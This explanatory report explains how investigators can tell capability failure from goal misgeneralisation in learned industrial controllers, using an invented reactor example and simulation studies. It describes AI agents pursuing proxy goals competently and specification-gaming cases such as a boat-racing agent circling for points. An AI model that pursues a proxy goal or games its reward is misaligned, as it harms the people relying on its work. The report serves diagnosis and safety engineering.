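# Telling capability failure from goal misgeneralisation in industrial controller incidents

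## Learned controllers in industrial plants and the two ways they fail

A learned controller is a control policy that engineers train instead of writing by hand. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score better. In a plant, such a controller may control how much coolant a reactor gets or when a boiler fires. It can run well for months and then do harm when conditions change, for example because a new recipe releases more heat or a heat exchanger has fouled.

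Investigators of such an incident choose between two explanations that call for different repairs. In a capability failure, the controller no longer acts competently towards any relevant goal, or lacks what it needs to reach the intended one. In goal misgeneralisation, the controller remains competent and could achieve the intended goal, but steers the plant towards a different one that coincided with it during training. The distinction comes from machine-learning research on simulated agents. Published evidence from real plants is thin, so it matters whether each claim rests on a definition, a simulation, a test plant, an operating plant or an invented example.

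### The layers of plant control

The smallest unit of plant control is the loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the setpoint) and computes a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or motor applies it. A flow loop, for instance, measures the water passing through a pipe and moves a valve until the flow matches the setpoint. Most local loops use a PID controller, a formula that computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Many applications of reinforcement learning at this level tune the PID formula or build on it rather than replace it, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona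 and colleagues, 2025).

Supervisory control sits above the local loops. It chooses their setpoints and switches equipment on or off, often for economic reasons. Bloor and colleagues, for example, describe a scheduling layer that moves setpoints as electricity prices or demand change. A learned controller at this level doesn't move valves directly. It sets a target flow, and a local loop adjusts the valve to reach it. If a valve behaved oddly during an incident, the fault may therefore lie in either the learned controller or the local loop.

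Interlocks are protective functions independent of both layers. An interlock forces equipment into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the cause, for example by shutting off the feed to a reactor. The most formal version is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. According to NIST, engineers often keep this system independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure there cannot disable it, although some modern designs let the two communicate.

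A fallback controller is a gentler protection: a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the learned one looks unfit, and the plant keeps running. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a test plant at the Technical University of Darmstadt. There the learned controller overrides the rule-based supervisory control of a heating network, while local control of pumps and valves stays active underneath. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves a permitted range (45 to 85 °C when the factory is in production), the rule-based control takes over until the temperature is back in range.

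Plants record much of this traffic in a historian, a database of time-stamped measurements, commands and alarms.

### Policy, reward and critic

Bloor and colleagues introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a toy process whose state is a temperature and a concentration. The controller picks an action, such as "high coolant flow", and the process moves probabilistically to a new state. From a medium temperature, high coolant flow leads to a low temperature nine times in ten and otherwise changes nothing. A cost function penalises energy use or distance from the target state.

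The policy is the rule that turns what the controller reads into what it does. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes the system's current state, and possibly a reference such as a setpoint, and returns a control input. In a learned controller, this function is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The tutorial cautions that engineers often feed in all the measurements they have without knowing whether these amount to the full state. The Darmstadt controller reads inputs including storage temperatures, heat demand, equipment status and energy prices. Every three minutes, it chooses an operating mode for each boiler, generator and storage tank it controls.

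The reward is the number that training tries to make large. It arrives after each step, and what counts is the sum over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. (Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Industrial rewards usually mix several aims. At Darmstadt the reward combines the money spent on gas, electricity and maintenance with penalties for missed temperatures and for switching machines on too often, and somebody has to decide how many cents a missed degree is worth. If that decision is wrong, bad behaviour scores well. Such an error is reward misspecification, and it is a different fault from goal misgeneralisation, which can occur when the reward is entirely correct.

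A controller trained with a correct reward can still learn a wrong goal, partly because of what remains after training. When training ends before the controller enters service, the plant receives a fixed policy that maps readings to actions, and the reward plays no further part in its decisions. The policy only has to have scored well under the training conditions, which it can do without referring to the quantity that the reward measured.

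Many training methods also use a critic, which estimates the future reward to expect from a given state and action. This helps with slow processes. Extra coolant may cool a vessel only some minutes later, so training on immediate reward alone would give the controller little incentive to open the valve. *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021) reports simulation tests of actor-critic methods. In these methods, one network (the actor) chooses the action, a second (the critic) estimates its long-run value, and training adjusts the actor to favour actions that the critic rates higher. Engineers can keep the critic after training as a second source of evidence about what the controller learned.

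Industrial plants are prone to distribution shift, a difference between training and operating conditions. Exploring on live equipment is costly and risky, so, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, data from real systems vary little and cover only a small part of the possible states and actions. Engineers can train in a plant simulator instead, but then any difference between the simulator and the plant is itself a distribution shift. Model-free reinforcement learning, the most widely used family of methods, learns a policy without first learning how the process behaves, and Schoellig and colleagues state that it comes with no safety guarantees. Interlocks and fallback controllers have to provide those guarantees.

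Few industrial uses of learned controllers are known as of 2026. The automation supplier Yokogawa reports that its learned controllers run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025) and that one has been formally adopted for a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2023). Both accounts describe operating plants but come from the vendor, and the savings claimed for Fadhili are still under evaluation. For industrial energy systems, Lademann and colleagues found very few studies that went beyond simulation.

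### An invented reactor

This report uses the following invented example, with invented numbers, throughout. A reactor produces heat, and coolant flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries it away. The core should stay at 80 °C. A learned controller reads the core and jacket temperatures and sends a coolant-flow setpoint to a local loop that moves the valve. An alarm sounds when the core passes 85 °C, and an interlock stops the feed at 95 °C. The fallback is a plain PID controller that acts on the core temperature.

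The reward is correct. At each step the controller loses (core − 80)² points, so a core at 80 costs nothing and a core at 83 costs 9. But throughout training the jacket sat exactly 10 °C below the core. (A real jacket would lag and wobble; the example makes the gap exact to keep the arithmetic clean.) Put jacket = core − 10 into a different penalty, (jacket − 70)², and the result is

(core − 10 − 70)² = (core − 80)².

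The two penalties match at every step of training, so "hold the jacket at 70" scores exactly as well as "hold the core at 80", and more training of the same kind could never favour one over the other. The jacket temperature is a proxy, a quantity that was correlated with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it in operation.

Then the plant introduces a new recipe that releases heat 1.8 times as fast. Heat crosses the vessel wall in proportion to the temperature difference across it, so the gap between core and jacket widens from 10 °C to 18 °C. To keep the core at 80 °C, the jacket must now be at 62 °C, which is well within the coolant system's capacity. Start-ups in training took the jacket through 62 °C and the core through 80 °C many times, but never both at once.

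Two things might happen next. In the swinging run, the controller does not respond sensibly to the unfamiliar pair of readings. Coolant flow swings between its lower and upper limits, and both temperatures wander. In the steady run, the controller smoothly raises the coolant flow to cope with the extra heat and holds the jacket at 70 °C, while the core settles at 88 °C.

| | Swinging run | Steady run |
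|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow | Swings between its limits | Settles at a new, higher value |
| Jacket temperature | Wanders between about 55 and 72 °C | Holds at 70 °C |
| Core temperature | Wanders between 74 and 89 °C | Holds at 88 °C |
| Alarm at 85 °C | Sounds | Sounds |
| Average penalty per step | 21 | 64 |

The swinging run is a capability failure and the steady run is goal misgeneralisation. In the last row, the incompetent controller loses about 21 points a step, a third of what the competent one loses, if the core spends equal time at every temperature between 74 and 89 °C. A poor score therefore shows that something went wrong, but its size is not enough to tell which failure occurred.

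Intermediate cases are possible. A controller that gave equal weight to the core's deviation from 80 °C and the jacket's deviation from 70 °C would also have earned a perfect score in training. Under the new recipe, it would settle with the core at 84 °C and the jacket at 66 °C, one degree short of the alarm, and quite possibly nobody would investigate.

Simulations show that the same trained agent can fail in both ways. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, ending with a lower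 score than it would usually have earned by doing nothing. Saying that the agent pursued the goal of following its partner describes its behaviour, and the definition Shah and colleagues use does not require an inner desire. The same applies to the reactor controller and its jacket.

The jacket case also closely resembles a result from a video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

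In both reactor runs, operators would at first see only an alarm based on the core temperature, which has just passed 85 °C. The alarm would not show them whether the valve was swinging or the jacket was steady. The sensible response in either run is to hand the coolant to the fallback controller and let it bring the core back to 80 °C. If they do so within a minute or two, the valve in the swinging run may not have completed a single swing, and the core in the steady run will still be on its way up to 88 °C. The quick handover protects the batch but cuts short the behaviour that would have distinguished the two runs.

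## How the two failures are defined and told from other causes

The same alarm sounds in both the swinging and the steady reactor runs, so an investigator needs a definition precise enough to apply to the other evidence. Two research groups each published one in 2022. The definitions agree on both runs but disagree on some other cases. Langosco and colleagues worked only with simulated agents, while Shah and colleagues also used language models and a toy example. Neither group applied its definition to an industrial plant.

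### The two definitions

Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation if, after the shift, the policy earns a low reward and behaves more like an agent than a device. In their terms, an agent is a policy that acts as though it were maximising some reward, and a device is one that follows a rule without optimising anything. They decide between the two by comparing how probable the recorded behaviour is under each description. In the steady run, the aim of holding the jacket at 70 °C explains the changes in coolant flow, so the controller counts as an agent, and its low reward makes the run a case of goal misgeneralisation. No such aim explains the swinging valve, so that run is a capability failure.

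Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a simulated maze small enough to compute the probabilities explicitly. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. Another had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the first policy was an agent and about a 7% probability that the second was. The researchers concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

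Shah and colleagues did not use the probabilities and added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a system as capable of a task if somebody can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch, for example by further training on a small amount of data. The system's behaviour before any tuning must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. If the system isn't capable of the intended goal, they call the incident a capability failure, however purposeful the behaviour looked. They describe this definition of capability as provisional.

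The steady run seems to meet the added condition. The controller reads the core temperature, and the coolant system can bring the jacket down to 62 °C. A controller that already regulates one temperature smoothly should need little training to regulate another, though this has not been tested.

Both definitions have to exclude trivial goals, because any behaviour fits the goal of behaving that way. One could say that the swinging controller's goal is to swing the valve. When Shah and colleagues chose their examples, they required a non-trivial task on which the system scored close to the best possible. They left "non-trivial" to judgement, but training narrows the choice of goals, because holding the jacket at 70 °C earned a perfect score throughout the reactor's training and swinging the valve never did.

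*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a formal account in which goal misgeneralisation is most dangerous when situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy are very rare in training and very common in operation. In the reactor, such situations go from absent in training to constant in operation, because the new recipe widens the gap between core and jacket.

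This gives the investigator a quick way to rule out an explanation. If the gap had stayed at its training value of 10 °C during the incident, the core would have been at 80 °C when the jacket was at 70 °C, and pursuing the jacket goal could not have caused the alarm.

### Where the definitions disagree

Shah and colleagues illustrate their terms with a toy assistant that books flights. It describes each flight by three features: total cost, number of stops, and whether any part of the trip is at night. It learns a weight for each feature from the user's past choices, then picks the flight with the best weighted total. For this example, they count changing the weights as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features counts them.

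The definitions disagree in an invented extension of the example. The user wants the fewest daytime flights, and in her past bookings the trip with the fewest was always the cheapest, so the assistant learns to prefer cheap trips. When prices change, it still picks the cheapest trip without error, but the user ends up flying during the day. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralisation because the reward is low and the behaviour is plainly goal-directed, but Shah and colleagues' definition makes it a capability failure because the assistant has no feature for what she wants and no change of weights can supply one.

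Equipment limits can cause the same disagreement in a plant. If the new recipe released so much heat that full coolant flow could not hold the core at 80 °C, a controller that held the jacket at 70 °C would still be pursuing the wrong goal, but pursuing the right one would not have kept the core at that temperature either. The stricter definition is more useful to an investigator because it reserves the label of goal misgeneralisation for cases in which the right goal was achievable.

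*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that the two failures are often hard to tell apart, and that in real-world settings a wrong goal may often lead to capability failure. This could happen in the reactor. By holding the jacket at 70 °C, the controller takes the core to 88 °C. The controller may have little training experience at that temperature, so its responses could become erratic. An investigator who looked only at the last ten minutes would see the valve swinging but miss the orderly control that came before.

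### Rescoring the incident with the training reward

A failure is goal misgeneralisation only if the reward was correct, so an investigator has to check the reward too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of systems that met an objective as literally specified but didn't achieve its intended purpose. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over without stacking it. In a boat-racing game, an agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles hitting the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

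Langosco and colleagues note in a footnote that behaviour exploiting a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. An investigator can therefore check for a misspecified reward by computing the training reward from the incident measurements. The reactor's steady run loses 64 points a step on the correct reward. If the engineers had mistakenly written the penalty as (jacket − 70)², the same run would lose nothing, and the fault would lie in the reward formula.

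A score is best judged as high or low against what the intended behaviour would have scored under the same conditions. For example, the reward might also have deducted 100 points a step for the extra coolant needed to bring the core from 88 °C down to 80 °C. The steady run would lose 64 points a step for its hot core, which looks poor beside the scores from training, but the intended behaviour would lose 100 for coolant. The reward would therefore favour the hot core by 36 points a step. Real plant rewards that mix several aims, like the one at Darmstadt, can have the same problem.

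Rescoring also requires knowing what the reward was. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. This could be goal misgeneralisation, or the feedback could have been at fault, since raters were told during training to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers. One of the developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right. When a plant's reward is a formula, rescoring can be exact, provided the engineers kept the version they used in training.

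### Faults, staff errors and tampering

An investigator should check the sensors before rescoring an incident, because a sensor fault can produce a falsely high score or a low score that isn't the controller's fault. If the core sensor drifted until it read 8 °C low, a sound controller would hold the reading at 80 °C while the core was actually at 88 °C. Rescoring from the recorded readings would give no penalty, so the incident would wrongly look like a gamed reward. If the investigator used the true temperature instead, the penalty would be 64 points a step and the incident would wrongly look like goal misgeneralisation.

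The table lists the main causes of a hot core, with invented details about the reactor. The setpoint row applies to a version of the controller that takes its target from staff.

| Cause | What happens in the reactor | First fact that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | The core sensor reads 8 °C low | An independent thermometer disagrees with the sensor |
| Equipment fault | The coolant valve sticks | Measured flow does not follow the flow that the controller requested |
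| Wrong setpoint | An operator enters 88 °C instead of 80 °C | The target in force differs from the one in the approved recipe |
| Deliberate tampering | An intruder alters the controller's weights | The running software, settings or commands do not match the authorised ones |
| Reward misspecification | The reward charges too much for coolant | The incident scores at least as well as the intended behaviour would have |
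| Goal misgeneralisation | The controller holds the jacket at 70 °C | A proxy keeps its training value while the core leaves its own, and the controller could have held the core at 80 °C |
| Capability failure | Coolant flow swings between its limits | No relevant goal accounts for the actions, or the controller lacked something the intended goal needs |

Tampering is the hardest of these to exclude, because an intruder who can falsify readings or commands can imitate most of the other rows.

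The causes can also combine. A core sensor that sticks at 60 °C is an equipment problem, but it may also give the controller a pair of readings that never occurred in training, and the controller may respond by swinging the valve. Replacing the sensor would end the incident but leave in service a controller that cannot handle the next stuck sensor, so the investigator should record both causes.

### Wrong goal or wrong belief

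The hardest distinction to draw is between a controller with the wrong goal and one with the right goal but a wrong belief. "Belief" here means only an estimate that the controller's actions depend on.

Consider a reactor controller that has no core reading. It sees the jacket temperature and estimates the core by adding 10 °C, which was correct throughout training. Its target is the right one, a core at 80 °C. Under the new recipe it holds the jacket at 70 °C, its estimate of the core stays at 80 °C, and the real core settles at 88 °C. Every movement of the valve is the same as in the steady run. The penalty it computes is

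((jacket + 10) − 80)² = (jacket − 70)²,

so the right target with the wrong estimate leads to the same actions as the wrong target.

Both controllers meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, because both earn a low reward and look goal-directed. Shah and colleagues' condition can separate them. The controller without a core reading lacks information that the intended goal requires, so its failure is a capability failure, like that of the flight assistant that had no feature for daytime flights.

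Whether a controller meets that condition can depend on the setting chosen. After brief training on the new recipe alone, the controller could learn to add 18 °C instead of 10 °C. It would then hold the core at 80 °C and appear capable, although it still could not tell one recipe from the other. A fairer setting includes both recipes, with no signal of which is running. Even then, the controller might succeed if it could also read the coolant flow, which would indicate the recipe because the hotter one needs more coolant to hold the same jacket temperature.

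In the simulated sphere-visiting task, the agent received its past reward as an input, so it had information about the penalties for following the wrong partner, but it kept following that partner. Similarly, the original reactor controller receives a core reading of 88 °C at every step and does not correct for it.

Some controllers have separate components that an engineer can inspect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the state will change and one that predicts the reward. In a reactor controller built this way, the error of assuming that the core is 10 °C above the jacket would be in the first model, and the error of aiming for a jacket at 70 °C would be in the second. Langosco and colleagues divide the two similarly, saying that capabilities roughly correspond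 to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to the reward. But a policy that consists of a single network has no such labelled parts, and either error is a pattern in its weights. For such a controller, an investigator can more easily establish whether the available readings contained the information needed to pursue the intended goal than find the error in the weights.

### Whether the split depends on the observer

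If the same actions can fit a wrong goal or a wrong belief, one could object that the difference lies in the observer's description rather than in the controller. Shah and colleagues accept part of this objection. They base their idea of a goal on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system by treating it as if it had aims, and they note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, the agent in the coin game might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level.

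Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that judging an agent's targets is itself a capability, which complicates the division between capability failure and goal misgeneralisation. He studied simulated agents that plan by generating target states and then trying to reach them. Some targets are impossible to reach, so he adds a network, the evaluator, that learns to reject them. To judge a target, the evaluator must estimate whether and how the agent can reach it. Zhao argues that a better evaluator reduces both kinds of failure, though he still calls the division a sensible abstraction from a behavioural standpoint.

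His point is an argument against a clean split between capabilities and goals inside the agent. It is a much weaker objection to a split in behaviour, which is justified only if it predicts what the controller will do under new conditions. It did so in the coin game. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, which was evidence against the wall being its goal.

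The reactor allows a similar prediction. If the plant later runs a mild recipe that releases heat at half the original rate, the gap between core and jacket shrinks to 5 °C. A controller that aims to hold the jacket at 70 °C will then leave the core at 75 °C, which is too cold. An observer who thought the controller wrongly believed the core was always 10 °C above the jacket would also predict 75 °C. Choosing between the wrong goal and the wrong belief therefore doesn't change the forecast, though it does affect the repair if the controller lacks a core reading. An observer who put the steady run down to general incompetence would have no reason to expect any particular value.

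Ngo and colleagues also predict, from argument rather than experiment, how a repair would affect each failure. In a policy that plans with learned models, a better model of how the environment behaves would probably reduce capability failures. If the learned reward is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

These predictions count only if the investigator names the goal before seeing how the controller behaves under the new conditions, because anyone can find a goal that fits behaviour they have already seen.

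### The division in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), makes a distinction that looks similar. It covers hazards that can arise even when a vehicle's electronics are free of faults, explicitly including those from AI-based algorithms. Other standards cover electronic faults and cyberattacks. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so it is only an analogy for industrial plants.

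ISO divides the causes of these hazards into two kinds of insufficiency, each of which does harm when particular conditions trigger it. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, an adaptive cruise control's specification is incomplete about the distance to keep, so the car follows the vehicle in front too closely. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability", such as limited sensor range or computing performance. If an emergency braking system brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the performance insufficiency is its inaccurate perception.

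Most capability failures would fit under performance, and a misspecified reward fits under specification. The controller without a core reading could fit under either, depending on whether anyone had specified a core sensor.

Goal misgeneralisation does not clearly belong under specification or performance. In the steady run, the written requirement of a core at 80 °C was right, and the controller had the sensors and coolant to meet it. The case could still count as a specification failure under a broad definition like that of Krakovna and colleagues, who include the choice of training environment in the task specification. By that definition, the reactor's specification was incomplete because its training conditions never separated the core's temperature from the jacket's. Classifying the case as a performance failure would lead the engineers to seek better sensors or faster computers, neither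 of which would stop the controller from holding the jacket at 70 °C.

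## How a controller comes to fail in each way

Training determines how a controller behaves in the situations it was trained on, but not in others. This gap can lead to either capability failure or goal misgeneralisation, as a simplified version of the invented reactor shows.

### What training leaves open

Suppose that at each step the controller changes the coolant flow by

a × (core − 80) + b × (jacket − 70)

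litres per minute, and that training only has to find the weights a and b. During training the jacket always sat 10 °C below the core, so the two brackets were always equal. If the core was 3 °C too hot, so was the jacket, and the controller added 3 × (a + b) litres per minute. Training could find a good value for the sum, say 2, but every way of splitting that sum earned the same score.

Under the new recipe the jacket sits 18 °C below the core, and the split starts to matter. The flow stops changing when the formula gives zero. With jacket = core − 18, that happens at

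core = 80 + 4b.

| Weight on core (a) | Weight on jacket (b) | Under the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Core stays at 80 °C |
| 1 | 1 | Core settles at 84 °C |
| 0 | 2 | Core settles at 88 °C, jacket at 70 °C |
| −10 | 12 | Core heats until the interlock stops the feed at 95 °C |

The controller with all its weight on the jacket produces the steady run, which is goal misgeneralisation. The controller with weights of −10 on the core and 12 on the jacket is incompetent. When the core is at 84 °C and the jacket is still at 70 °C, it cuts the coolant by 40 litres per minute, although in training it would have added 8 for a core that hot. The same training and the same new recipe can therefore lead to either failure, depending on a difference in weights that could not be detected from any training score.

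A controller with only two weights would be unlikely to end up with such a lopsided pair, but a neural network has far more weights and far more ways to fit its training. Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of a network's weights can both do well in training and then behave very differently in new conditions. Which setting emerges depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

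### Routes to capability failure

The incompetent reactor controller fails when it has to extrapolate beyond its training. A network outputs an action for any readings, including combinations that never occurred in training, for which its actions were never scored. Narrow training makes this worse. Langosco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work with video games, note that agents trained without enough variety tend to memorise simple action sequences. A reactor controller trained on a single start-up profile might likewise memorise a timetable of coolant flows, which would be wrong if the feed arrived late.

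Changed dynamics can make a controller fail even when every reading looks familiar. Suppose that each correction in training cancelled 1.4 times the temperature error, so an error of 5 °C became −2 °C and then 0.8 °C. These corrections were a little aggressive, but the temperature settled. In winter the cooling water arrives at 10 °C instead of 30 °C. It is then 60 °C colder than the 70 °C jacket instead of 40 °C colder, so each litre removes roughly 1.5 times as much heat. The same correction now cancels 2.1 times the error, so 5 °C becomes −5.5 °C and then about 6 °C, and the swings grow until the coolant flow hits its limits. The result looks much like the swinging run, but here the controller is responding as it learned to and the plant has changed.

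Corrupted inputs do damage even if the plant behaves as before. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examine benchmark results for a simulated running robot that had trained without noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on what the robot observed cut its score by 84%. Noise of the same nominal size on its actions cut the score by 34%. (The two aren't necessarily equally severe disturbances, as the researchers point out.)

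An input's meaning can also change while its values still look normal. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows which side it is on. Later it starts on the right 70% of the time, but somebody has mirrored the camera, so the agent still sees "left" in 70% of cases. The agent cannot detect the change from its observations until it moves. The same could happen in a plant if a technician swapped the sensor cables of two identical reactors. Each controller would then receive plausible temperatures from the wrong reactor.

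If the readings leave out necessary information entirely, two situations that need different actions produce the same readings, and no policy that acts only on those readings can be right in both. The reactor controller with no core sensor had this problem when the recipe changed.

Even a well-informed controller can do nothing more once its actuators are saturated, meaning that its valves or pumps are at their limit. Suppose a third recipe releases heat three times as fast as the original. The gap between core and jacket widens to 30 °C, so the jacket would have to be at 50 °C, but full coolant flow brings it down only to 58 °C. The core settles at 88 °C, as in the steady run, but here the jacket is far below its training value and the coolant flow is at its maximum, which is the correct response.

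Apart from the simulated robot, these cases are invented, and they show only that each route is possible.

### Two conditions for a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough for the controller to learn skills that still work after the shift, because otherwise it becomes incompetent. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards, because a policy with a high training score must have been pursuing something correlated with the reward.

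Both conditions are easy to meet. Langosco and colleagues argue that almost every real task needs varied training and that complex environments contain many proxies. Training that varies in the wrong ways can therefore remove capability failure while making room for goal misgeneralisation. A reactor controller that has practised on hundreds of start-ups and feed rates, all with the same 10 °C gap, will be very good at holding a temperature steady, but it may hold the wrong temperature.

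Meeting both conditions doesn't make the failure inevitable, because the same training can produce a controller that puts all its weight on the core or one that puts it all on the jacket. Inductive bias mostly determines which one results. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they rest on simpler features or because they are denser, meaning that the agent encounters them more often than it encounters the real reward.

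In the two-weight reactor controller, a change as small as rescaling one reading can alter what the controller learns, even if the reward stays the same. If training starts both weights at zero and uses plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the size of its reading, the two weights grow equally and the core later settles at 84 °C. If an engineer had tripled the scale of the jacket reading before training, its weight would have grown three times as fast, and each unit of weight would have had three times the effect. The jacket reading would then have had nine times the core reading's influence, and the core would have settled at 87.2 °C.

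Density could matter in a real vessel because coolant reaches the jacket some time before it reaches the core. A controller in training would get feedback from the jacket sooner, which may make the jacket easier to learn from. This is a guess about plants, but Langosco and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

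The proxy need not be perfect, either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner. To their surprise, these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. So the reactor example probably doesn't need an exact 10 °C gap.

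### Demonstrations in simulated worlds

The standard demonstrations date from 2022. In CoinRun, the video game in which an agent ran past the moved coin, the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. The levels were different every time, so the agent built real skill. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, they also made the coin invisible. The agent scored almost the same as when it could see the coin, which suggests that the coins it did collect were ones it had bumped into on the way. (Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.)

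In the slides for a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure in the same game. When they changed the contrast of the image the agent received, its skills failed to carry over, although moving the coin had left them intact. The capability failure is an illustration rather than a measured result.

Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent shows a similar pair of failures. It followed a misleading partner, but got stuck when its view was flipped. The order of the spheres changed every episode, and working it out alone meant losing points on wrong guesses, so the agent lost fewer points by watching the expert partner. It was never rewarded for following, though its training did include a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made it easier to learn to follow the partner. This example deserves extra weight because the failure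 appeared in an agent that other researchers had built for another purpose.

In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the proxy is something the agent needs. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that show the keys it is carrying. A plant has many such intermediate quantities, such as stored heat, which is worth having only if somebody will use it.

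A shift can come from the passage of time alone, as in a small grid world built by Shah and colleagues. Apples earn a point, monsters cost a point, and shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting. In a 200-step test, the monsters were often all gone after the early steps, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its goal was not completely wrong. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free periods, did not have this problem.

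A controller can also cause the shift itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, an agent that was still learning earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better always earned it more points. Once it was good, it cleared most of its worlds of trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

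None of this says how often the failure occurs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it.

### Which plant changes can lead to which failure

Wibowo and colleagues divide a control step into five components and define a distribution shift as a change in at least one of them. The components are the state at the start of a run, the observation (how the state turns into readings), the policy implementation (how the software and hardware turn the trained weights into actions), the dynamics (how the state responds to actions), and the reward. Their evidence comes from simulations. The table applies these components to the reactor, using invented examples of changes.

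| What changes | Example | As a capability failure | As goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A batch starts with a hot core and a cold jacket | The unfamiliar pair of readings sets the coolant flow swinging | The controller cuts the coolant to warm the jacket to 70 °C, and the core overheats |
| Observation | A sensor is noisier or in a new place | Coolant flow jumps about with a noisy core reading | A relocated jacket sensor reads 5 °C low, so holding it at 70 °C leaves the core at 85 °C |
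| Policy implementation | New hardware rounds numbers more coarsely | Coolant flow lurches between a few coarse values | Possible only if rounding removes the core's influence and spares the jacket's |
| Dynamics | The new recipe releases heat 1.8 times as fast | The controller cuts the coolant as the core heats | The jacket holds at 70 °C and the core at 88 °C |
| Reward | The plant starts to charge for coolant | No change in a fixed policy's actions | No change in a fixed policy's actions |

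The reward row is different because a fixed policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions. If managers now want to save coolant, the controller behaves as before and would still score well on the reward it was trained with. Its specification is out of date, which is neither a capability failure nor goal misgeneralisation. Controllers that keep learning in service or receive their reward as an input are exceptions.

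Under this division, the moved coin is a change of initial state, because Wibowo and colleagues treat a layout fixed at the start of a run as part of the initial state. The misleading partner is a change in dynamics, and the altered contrast and the flipped view are changes in observation. These examples do not establish that bad readings cause incompetence and changes in the process cause wrong goals. The researchers chose the changes to produce clear examples, and the relocated jacket sensor and the winter cooling water are both exceptions to that pattern.

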